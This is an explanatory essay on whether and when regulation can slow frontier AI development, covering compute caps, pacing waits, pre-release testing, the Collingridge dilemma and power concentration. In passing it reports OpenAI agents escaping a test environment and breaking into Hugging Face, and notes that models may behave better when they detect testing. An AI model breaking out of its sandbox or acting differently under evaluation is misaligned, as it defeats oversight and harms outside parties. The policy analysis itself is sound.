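# Can regulation slow AI progress? The case for doubting rushed rules, and the replies

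## The claim and the terms it depends on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For years academics and campaigners debated whether governments should slow the development of these models, and in 2026 legislatures took up the question. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes two events that were part of the reason. In July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies also signed a statement asking Washington to help develop the means of slowing down. Many of those who want a slowdown worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable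 AI systems. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California lawmakers opened their new session in December with bills that would let a state agency suspend the training of a model, or cap the computing power used for AI research.

People who doubt that such laws will work are just as easy to find, and often they want the laws themselves. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, and fears that without a ready-made method they will shut down a lab or two, or forbid new releases. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that rapid progress could push decision-makers into overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. Both describe rushed regulation, meaning rules that a legislature enacts under pressure of a deadline or crisis, before anyone has worked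 out their design, measurement and enforcement.

Writing rules slowly also has a drawback, because AI can change a lot in the meantime. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) relays a complaint from the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that one international standard on AI risk management took four to five years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. If that rate held for four years, the length would grow roughly four-thousandfold.

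### Four claims that sound like one

"Regulation won't work" can mean at least four things, and arguments about it tend to slide between them.

The boldest is that *rules cannot slow AI*, because companies will evade them, move abroad or find another route to the same capability. Before testing this one has to say whose AI. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", in a remark that Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports, the reason was that China would not pause and might pull ahead. But that objection takes for granted that an American rule would slow American companies! It is an argument about whether the rule is wise. (The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, disputes part of it: AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American labs would also slow China, by leaving Chinese companies weaker models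 to copy and worse methods to steal.)

A binding rule would support the claim that regulation "cannot" slow AI progress if the companies it covered reached each level of capability as early as they would have without it. This comparison is hard to make because nobody can observe what the companies would have built without the rule. A single delay clearly traceable to a rule would refute the claim, but ten failed rules would not prove it, because another rule might still work.

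The comparative claim is that *rushed rules do worse than deliberate ones*. A loophole in a hurried law is weak evidence for this unless slower drafting would have closed it. The EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, yet LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes an incident that would escape its reporting duty because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has used guidelines to extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches. Useful evidence would compare hurried rules with slow ones on similar problems and count the harm that occurred while the slow ones were in preparation. The claim holds if hurried rules fail more often even after counting that harm, but not if legislatures repair them quickly or if waiting does more harm than the errors.

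The rules are being developed in a hurry. The AI Futures Project spent "the better part of a week" on its first set of domestic proposals in the summer of 2026. In November, two of its members, Larsen and Dean (2026), published a fuller scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* and said that they were not very confident in any given detail. By December, a California bill, SB 27, contained similar provisions.

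A third complaint is that *safety rules fail to prevent the concentration of power, or add to it*. Concentration of power here means that a few companies, officials or states control advanced AI and the wealth or force it brings. The first half of the claim is easy to support, because it is true of any rule under which power goes on concentrating, but it is a weak objection to a rule meant to prevent accidents. The second half requires a mechanism. Compliance costs might drive out smaller developers, large developers might bend the regulator towards their own interests (regulatory capture), or officials might use a discretionary power against a company they dislike. The AI Futures Project concedes that this last danger applies to one of its own proposals, in which outside assessors would judge how much risk each company creates. A limit on computing power that applies equally to every company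 gives a malicious government fewer opportunities to single one out.

A rule would be evidence against the charge if new developers kept entering under it and outsiders gained some check on the large ones. Its effects have to be compared with what happens without rules, which is not a neutral baseline. Chan and colleagues point out that automating AI research could by itself leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people.

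Finally, *rules do not suffice on their own*. Many of the strongest advocates of rules accept this, and it does not mean that rules achieve nothing. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power going to capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway recursive self-improvement) by a year, which they think is most likely too little. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that safety requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and therefore probably requires an international agreement. Serious harm from companies that had complied fully, or from developers beyond the law's reach, would support the claim. A rule that kept risk low without help from treaties, technical research or voluntary restraint would refute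 it.

### What goes into AI progress, and what an authority can count

According to Larsen and Dean, a rule that slows AI must either reduce one of the inputs to development or make companies use their inputs less efficiently. The inputs are computing power, algorithms, data, skilled people and, increasingly, AI systems that do research.

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest to observe, because it comes from physical chips in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Laws measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a compute threshold is a total above which legal duties apply. The purpose of the compute is harder to establish. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish each category's share of compute for an independent auditor to verify. In their worked example,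 64% goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. The sorting is the weak step, because they admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities work, and much safety research improves capabilities too.

Algorithmic progress means better methods, which reach the same capability with less compute. A simple way to see why it matters is to multiply the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods

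A cap on training compute does not directly limit algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubled every year, a company under a fixed cap could after three years train models as though it had eight times the compute. But some efficiency gains may depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If gains grow with scale in this way, a cap on the size of training runs also prevents companies from getting some of the benefit of algorithmic progress.

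The ideas behind AI progress can't be counted, so progress has to be measured by its results. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text piece by piece. Its loss on a text it has not seen is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so a perplexity of ten means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted OpenAI's published figures for its models since GPT-3.5 and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A staff member of the evaluation group METR,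 quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls loss a better guide than compute alone because a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

However, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Models with similar losses can therefore differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Companies could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a model that never produced the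 letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They worry about subtler tricks, since an auditor would catch this one immediately.

Data are hard to police because companies can copy them, buy them or have a model write them. The AI Futures Project foresees a company under a compute limit paying an outside firm to generate training data, or training on the records of its own customers' conversations, and would forbid both. Researchers are easier to count, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could estimate their number from public sources. But headcount means less as machines take over the work. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (It also says that this is almost certainly an overstatement of the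 real gain in productivity.)

That leaves AI's own contribution to research, which may soon matter most and which outsiders see least. Chan and colleagues propose indirect measures, such as how researchers spend their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to capital instead of labour. They recommend using several together because no single one is reliable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives company figures on AI's share of research, how well people oversee AI agents and how compute is allocated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of an outside check. Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The obstacle here was confidentiality,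 which a law could get round by giving a regulator access to such evidence without making it public.

### Five kinds of rule

*Disclosure duties* require companies to give information to an authority or the public, as the EU AI Act does for serious incidents. They affect the speed of AI progress only if the information changes what somebody does.

*Tests required before release* make a launch conditional on the results. California's proposed AB 1 would have developers assess and address severe threats before they release a model or use it internally. Including internal use is important because a model that does AI research can speed up progress without reaching a customer.

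*Limits on inputs* restrict the resources used in development. SB 27 would authorise the California Office of Emergency Services to cap the compute companies use for frontier research.

*Limits on the rate of progress* govern how soon one advance may follow another. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Over six generations of models, the 14-day wait adds at most 84 days, and the legal version would add between one year and a year and a half. The true delay would be shorter, because older models and human researchers keep working during the wait. A fixed wait slows fast progress most, because it adds proportionally more time to a generation that takes three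 weeks than to one that takes a year.

*Bans* forbid an activity outright. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft ban that would stop dangerous advances in capability everywhere while preserving access to current, safe applications.

Real bills combine these. AB 1 also includes a power to suspend training. Leicht thinks slowing AI sustainably would take input limits, safety tests and speed limits in sequence.

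### Halting, pacing and steering

Rules of the same kind can be meant to slow AI development by different amounts. Halting development means stopping work on more capable models altogether, for a time or indefinitely. Pacing it means delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability without stopping work. Steering it means changing what companies build or how they build it, which may not affect the speed. Confusion usually starts when one phrase covers versions of all three, as "slowing down" does in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*.

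The difference between halting and pacing can be a single number. The AI Futures Project suggests that a rule might require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, which would slow research. If the minimum were 100%, no compute would remain for training, and the same rule, with the same auditors, would become a pause.

Slowing AI progress and pausing it are far apart politically. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, and wants to steer and slow progress instead. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the employees' July statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time gained to negotiate with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies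 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 would not solve the problem, and that the 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85.

A delay can also shrink after the rule ends, so measuring what the rule achieved means tracking progress beyond that point. Under a cap on capability, researchers keep finding better methods that their companies aren't yet allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call this stock of unused methods an overhang. Once the cap lifts, or a company breaks it, capability can jump most of the way back to its old trend. Larsen and colleagues still favour delay, provided the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm from the later jump.

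Steering also needs its own test. Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation, because a person can want slower progress without new safety standards, or strict standards without a slowdown. A reporting law that leaves the pace of AI unchanged is not evidence that rules cannot slow it, because slowing AI was not the law's purpose.

### Kinds of evidence

Arguments for and against acting early show which assumptions each side needs. Formal models of an AI race show what follows from such assumptions, though real companies may not fit them. The history of other industries shows what effects actual rules had, in conditions that only partly resemble AI. Evidence from AI laws already in force is more directly relevant but covers few years. Export controls and orders to withdraw AI models test what governments can do directly, and lobbying records show which rules companies thought worth fighting.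 Estimates of what proposed laws would achieve are the only source of numbers for rules that do not yet exist, and their reliability depends on the models used to produce them.

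## The case for waiting and the case for acting early

Arguments about when to regulate AI usually go back to the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do, because that depends on how people end up using it. Once the harm is obvious, companies and their customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

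*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviewed forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that governments had often coped with the dilemma. They did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. If a factory uses an entirely new process but its waste contains a known pollutant, regulators already know roughly what to do. Parson puts AI among the hard cases. The term "AI" covers many activities, so a law aimed at it can easily restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. In many of his success stories, the rules arrived after the damage had begun, which was good enough only because the damage was gradual and reversible. Many people who want to slow AI fear sudden, irreversible harm.

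Collingridge's solution gets less attention than his dilemma. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation cite him a lot without engaging deeply with his work. He thought people should make decisions they could later reverse or correct, instead of trying to predict better. This advice applies to legislatures as well as engineers, since a law can become as hard to change as a technology. Much of the disagreement about timing is over whether the law or the technology becomes hard to change first. Collingridge was also vague about when "early" ends and "late" begins, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) observe in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, so a legislature can't use the dilemma to determine whether it is already too late.

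### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball thinks the law might slow AI progress. He gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast 80,000 Hours, when he was a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He had recently spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan. Ball still puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or perhaps 90%.

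Ball's central claim is that regulation creates path dependency, meaning that the first choice narrows the later ones. Nobody knows yet whether AI companies will end up like utilities, selling much the same product at thin margins, or like Standard Oil. A rule that assumes one of these outcomes could help bring about the wrong one. Ball's example is open-weight models, which might be an important check on the power of large companies or might be a terrible idea. A law that suppressed them now would decide the question before anyone knew the answer.

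The technology is as unsettled as the economics. Researchers are trying to build AI that keeps learning new skills after its release. They might do this by letting a model process far more text at once, which would require little change to today's rules. They might instead have the model update its own weights as it works. Testing before release would then reveal much less about what the model could do a month later, and Ball thinks the rules would have to be quite different.

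He also worries that teachers, actors and therapists will fight to protect their jobs from AI with any public power available, including a new regulator created to prevent catastrophes.

Wiblin, summing up the case for waiting, added that legislatures tend to pass rules and then leave them alone. The case depends heavily on that premise, because path dependency would do very little harm if legislatures repaired bad laws within months.

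Ball supports early government action against some threats. Quantum computers will be able to break today's encryption, and he approves of the American government setting standards for stronger encryption before such computers exist. That threat is almost a mathematical certainty, and the remedy is known. He thinks defences against biological and cyber attacks come fairly close to this level of certainty, but rules for AI systems as a whole do not. He is happy to bet his own money on his picture of the future, but he says being 60 or 70% sure of it is not enough to impose policies on everyone else.

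California gave him two chances to apply this principle. SB 1047, a bill of 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models plan for and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Ball opposed it. He disliked its use of a compute threshold, thought its liability provisions premature, and was less sure than its supporters about what exactly the catastrophic risks were. Late amendments brought him closer, though he remained moderately opposed, and the governor vetoed the bill. About a month after the amendments OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It persuaded Ball that superhuman coding and mathematics were within sight. The next year he backed SB 53, a lighter law that mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans, although it too had a compute threshold. (He also credits better mutual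 understanding with the people behind SB 1047.)

Ball argues that California lost little by waiting, since no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weak evidence, because if the chance of such a catastrophe had been 5% that year, the delay would still have looked harmless nineteen times out of twenty. His change of mind also shows how slow lawmaking is. He needed a few weeks with a new model to see that the situation had changed, but the law he then supported took effect in 2026, more than a year after the model came out.

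In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI. According to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), he would lead a new team working on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gives his starting date as 6 July. OpenAI has an interest in regulators holding back, but Ball was arguing for restraint well before he took the job.

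### What waiting costs

Wiblin's main reply was that if a government waits until the danger is visible, it may not have the staff, tests or legal powers ready in time. He also thought legislators could learn from early rules by passing a modest one, watching how companies respond and adjusting it every year, much as a software company does with a product. And he doubted that a moment of clarity would ever come, because AI keeps changing.

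Ball answered that democratic government is supposed to react to what the public wants, and that American government in particular finds it very hard to do anything else. His answer explains why governments act late, but it doesn't show that acting late works when the harm is sudden.

Wiblin's point about learning also has a problem, because it conflicts with his remark that legislatures rarely revisit their rules. The lessons from an early law are useful only if somebody can act on them, which is more likely if the law expires after a fixed time or lets an agency amend the details.

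Another reply is that anyone who rejects a bill in favour of a better one should be able to describe the better one and give some reason to expect it to pass. Salib (2025), who is sceptical of most AI regulation, makes this argument in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. He was responding to Ball, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who accepted that AI could cause disasters but opposed bills meant to prevent them. His examples were SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, which in the version he defended required "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The critics complained of vague terms, understaffed enforcers and burdens on small companies. Salib thinks these complaints have some truth in them but would apply to any law. Both bills covered only developers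 spending more than $100 million on training, and both let those developers choose their own precautions.

Salib expected no federal safety law any time soon, and he has been right so far. By mid-2026, the closest thing to one was an executive order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and expressly ruled out any reading of it as mandatory licensing (Koonin, 2026, *Regulating AI Development*). His more general warning, that the failure of a decent bill usually leads to a worse law or none, has been less accurate. The failure of SB 1047 led to SB 53 within about a year, which Ball considers an improvement, though someone who wanted developers to owe the public a duty of care would call it a loss.

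Amodei used to favour waiting, at least for binding rules, but has changed his mind. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* cited the Collingridge dilemma to explain why his company, Anthropic, had supported only transparency laws until then. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety policy how badly a fixed list of requirements can go wrong. Items that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A statute is also much harder to rewrite than a company policy. So the plan was to make companies disclose what they knew, and to use that evidence to write narrower, better rules later.

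He now thinks it is time to regulate. His main reason is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws made the risk to banks and infrastructure concrete. He wants outside experts to test powerful models for the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants the government to be able to block models that fail. He still warns that anything stricter would get ahead of the evidence.

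The history Amodei recounts is a fair test of the waiting strategy, which partly worked. The first laws produced information, the danger became clearer, and a more specific proposal followed. But that proposal is not yet law, and Amodei worries that governments' first moves are at least a year behind the technology. At Anthropic's estimated rate of progress, the length of task AI can complete grows eightfold in a year.

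### What weak rules are worth

Transparency laws do almost nothing directly to stop a company from building dangerous AI, so people who want an international ban on superintelligence have to decide whether such laws are worth supporting.

The case for weak rules is mostly about what they make possible. A government can't restrict developers it hasn't identified, so a reporting duty is a practical step towards a stronger law. Published test results and protection for whistleblowers also make the public more likely to hear about a frightening incident in time to respond. Mandatory tests might even catch a serious fault, although a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

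It is much less clear whether small laws make politicians more willing to pass large ones. Psychologists have studied a similar question in individuals, testing whether people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a big one, and the results are mixed. A weak law can also let opponents argue that no other law is needed. California has followed the hopeful pattern, with SB 53 in 2025 and bills to suspend training and cap compute a little over a year later. However, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in between, and that incident might have led to the new bills without any earlier law.

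Campaigning for a weak rule takes time that could go to a stronger one. But a public statement of support takes a campaign group very little effort, and SB 53 was not competing with a stricter bill. In a case like that, even someone who thinks weak rules are nearly useless has little reason to oppose one.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in the coming year, and that the disaster would do 100 units of harm. Only a well-designed rule would prevent it. A rule written today has a 40% chance of being badly designed, and a bad rule would do 5 units of harm, counting the useful work it obstructs and the effort of repealing it after a year. A rule written a year from now would be well designed, because everyone will know more by then.

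Waiting leaves the year unprotected, for an expected cost of 5% of 100, or 5 units. Acting now goes wrong 40% of the time, and then the public bears the cost of the bad rule as well as the risk of the unprotected year:

0.4 × (5 + 5) = 4 units

So acting now is slightly better. But suppose Ball is right about path dependency, and a bad law lasts for years and does 20 units of damage before anyone removes it. Acting now then does 0.4 × (20 + 5) = 10 units of damage, twice as much as waiting. Waiting is better whenever a bad rule does more than 7.5 units of damage.

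| Assumptions | Rule now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 4 | 5 |
| A bad rule costs 20 units | 10 | 5 |
| A bad rule costs 20 units, and the year of waiting teaches nothing | 10 | 15 |

Waiting also becomes the better choice if the chance of disaster falls below about 3.3%, or if the chance of a bad design today rises above 50%. A legislature can't do much about how dangerous AI is this year, but it can limit the harm from a bad rule by writing an expiry date into the law.

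The last row of the table doesn't assume that a year's delay produces a sound rule. If the legislature learns nothing in that year, it faces the same chance of a bad design as before, after running 5 units of risk for no benefit. Even when bad laws are hard to remove, waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts that chance from 40% to less than 20%. People who want to wait for better information therefore need to explain who will collect it.

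(The example also favours acting in one way, because sound rules cost nothing to obey. With the starting numbers, a compliance cost of about 1.7 units for the extra year would wipe out the advantage.)

### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well at short notice. In the paper's view, AI could transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, nobody can say what risks that would bring, and some government oversight of such a technology is inevitable. Recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. A government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately, and may respond clumsily and harshly instead.

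The "radical" part is how much they would spend. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify paying for a measure even if there is a 95% chance that the money will be wasted. They worry more about hindering innovation than about wasting money, so they prefer measures that burden taxpayers to measures that burden developers.

In practice they would have companies report to the government on their most advanced models, protect employees who report dangers, pay for independent testing and hire many more technical staff. The duties this involves are mostly to supply information. They estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

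They also want legal definitions that an agency can update. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that figure would have required a new act. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have become more or less obsolete almost immediately. It would still have covered the companies that spent the most, so how much this matters depends on whether cheaper models are dangerous. Haste may not have caused this flaw, since earlier versions of the bill had a more flexible definition and the fixed figure was probably there to reassure start-ups.

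They also suggest if-then rules, which impose a duty that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test of dangerous skills. When the plan is to wait for evidence, people can always ask for a little more of it. Agreeing on the trigger in advance makes that harder.

Jack Clark of Anthropic agrees with all of the recommendations, but in *Import AI 456* he doubts the assurance that such powers are too slight to abuse, because a sufficiently motivated government can make a modest power far more forceful than its drafters intended. Winter and Bullock share some of this fear, so they do not recommend a large expansion of emergency powers. They also look favorably on a scheme Ball likes, in which the government licenses private bodies to supervise AI companies, but they think it would still need officials with enough technical knowledge to supervise those bodies.

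Optionality deals with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma much better than the second. It gives officials knowledge and saves them time, but it doesn't stop AI companies and their customers from becoming more powerful while the officials prepare. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and teachers to oppose limits on AI development as they come to rely on it, and concludes that no government could sustain such limits indefinitely. If he is right, a strict rule will be harder to pass in two years than today, however well informed the regulator is. Preparation also doesn't prevent harm that occurs before the government uses its new powers. In the worked example, it makes the year of waiting more productive but doesn't reduce the 5% risk.

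### Resilience

Policy can also limit the damage AI can do when prevention fails. Ball's exceptions to waiting were largely measures of this kind, such as better disease surveillance and cyberdefence, which are useful however AI develops. Koonin also recommends strengthening resilience, because he thinks no country can control what is developed elsewhere.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change, which is slowly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials that take years. Kapoor and colleagues see two common mistakes. The first is to assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.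 Many AI executives assume this, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. The second is to treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues would rather reform the institutions, for instance by finding ways to make drug testing faster.

They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making a few companies' models safe won't be enough, because someone will eventually misuse another model, and society will have to be able to withstand that.

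Resilience also affects timing, because a society that can absorb more damage can take longer over its laws. Suppose that better defences halve the damage from the disaster in the worked example, from 100 units to 50. With the other starting numbers unchanged, the loss from acting now is 0.4 × (5 + 2.5) = 3 units and the loss from waiting is 2.5. Both figures are lower than before, and waiting is now the better choice.

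The claim that institutions set the pace is convincing for medicine or office work, where an organisation has to adopt AI before much happens, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. Amodei expects biological attacks to be much harder to manage than cyberattacks, because the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender and the result could be far worse. Defences also take years to build, often in the same slow institutions that Kapoor and colleagues want to reform. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to people who would use that time to keep everything as it is.

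## How safety rules can concentrate power, and how they can limit it

A well-timed safety rule can prevent accidents and still concentrate power. Chakravorti argues in *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* that this has already begun, because regulators trying to protect the public have unintentionally strengthened the people pushing AI forward fastest. Whether a rule has this effect depends on details such as which companies it exempts and whether it covers what companies do with their models in private.

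### Compliance costs

Suppose safety rules cost every AI developer $10 million a year in testing, paperwork and legal fees. That would be half the research budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year, but only 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion. Some start-ups would close or sell themselves to a larger company, which might gain more from having fewer competitors than it spent on compliance.

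If the law exempted every developer that spends less than $100 million, the start-up would pay nothing and the large company would still pay 0.1%, so the law would slightly favour the start-up. But a developer that grew from $99 million to $101 million would suddenly owe $10 million, about a tenth of its budget, and might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a company that already complies. Duties that grow with a company's size avoid this problem. If they always cost 0.1% of research spending, crossing the threshold would cost the developer about $100,000.

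Waiting for approval can hurt a small company more than paying fees. If a start-up must wait three months for permission to sell its only product, it might spend $5 million and earn nothing during that time, while a large company still has income from its other products. A fee exemption doesn't solve this problem unless the start-up is also exempt from the wait.

Bills on frontier AI usually exempt small developers, as SB 1047 and the RAISE Act did with their $100 million thresholds. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Amodei made this point to critics who accused him of trying to shut out competitors. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected the largest training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any start-up, university or open-source group could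 raise. A rule that covers only those runs would apply to five to ten of the world's richest companies, and compliance would cost a small fraction of what they were already spending.

Belfield acknowledges that his case depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. If better methods let a small company build a dangerous model, the legislature must either lower the threshold, which brings back the burden on small firms, or leave that model uncovered.

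Compliance costs should also be compared with the other costs of building AI, which concentrate the industry even without regulation. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing. Meta spent about $27 billion on data centres in 2024, or 2,700 times the compliance cost in the example.

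OpenAI's history shows how power can concentrate without any AI safety law. ChatGPT made the start-up famous, but by one estimate it cost $700,000 a day to run. Within two months of the launch, OpenAI had turned to Microsoft for $10 billion in cash and computing credits. In return, Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider, gained the right to use its models, and was to receive 75% of its profits until the investment was repaid and 49% after that.

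Compliance costs may still do harm. European privacy law applied to firms of every size, and economists have measured its effects on competition. An AI law with the same scope could also be criticized for harming competition.

### Licences and the gap between insiders and the public

Another worry is that rules on who may develop or release a model will leave a few companies with much better AI than everyone else. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) made this argument four months after GPT-4's release. It responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI or Google.

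Howard argues that a general-purpose tool can't be guaranteed harmless. Nobody can build a computer that can't send a blackmail threat, for example. A capable AI model is a general-purpose tool too, so a developer can guarantee safety only by keeping the model to itself and offering the public a narrow, supervised service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company then have far more power than people outside, because they can retrain the model for new purposes, study how it works, and use it to build a better one, which widens their lead.

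Howard then asks what would happen if AI became the most powerful technology in history. Everyone who wants money or power would want the full model. Some would train their own, which he thought would cost about $100 million, an amount any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Others would use bribery or blackmail to steal one, since a model is just a file of numbers. Still others would seek positions at the companies or on the licensing board, which might become the most powerful body in the world. So the rule would keep the best AI from the public but not from the rich or the ruthless. Howard thought that enforcing it properly would require surveillance of every computer, because volunteers could train large models together over the internet, using the graphics chips in their gaming machines.

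Howard thinks licensing does only modest damage if AI stalls well short of this, but otherwise creates an imbalance of power that may be impossible to undo. In his view, the policy is most dangerous in the situation its supporters designed it for. He would rather regulate risky uses of AI, hold people liable for the harm they do with it, make them disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and support open-source models. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of less than a 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

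The United States never adopted the licensing he feared, but the gap opened anyway. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that companies that control access to the most advanced AI now see themselves as its governors, and argues that "good intentions are not a governance system." The government has also restricted access, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

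Howard was right that outsiders would find ways to copy powerful models. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. They used these for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The exchanges came through the supervised service, so a narrow interface protects a developer's lead less well than Howard assumed. So far, he has been wrong about the volunteers, because the open models closest to the frontier have come from well-funded companies. His forecast also looks less plausible now, since even Ball, who shares his suspicion of early rules, thinks superintelligence within 20 years is very likely.

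The claim that has held up worst is that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", on the grounds that a model does harm only when somebody uses it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them internally, so a law that covered only products for customers would not have applied.

That incident also points to the best reply to Howard, which is to regulate companies' private use of their models as well as public release. Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months, and the law requires a six-month review before release. By the time the public gets a model, the company has had its successor for two months. If AI speeds up research until the company finishes a model every month, the public will get each model just as the company finishes the one six generations later. A review that applies only to release therefore widens the gap between the company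 and the public, especially when progress is fastest. A review before internal use, which California's AB 1 would require, holds the company back along with everyone else. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model may help build the next one would do the same.

### Open-weight models as a check on power

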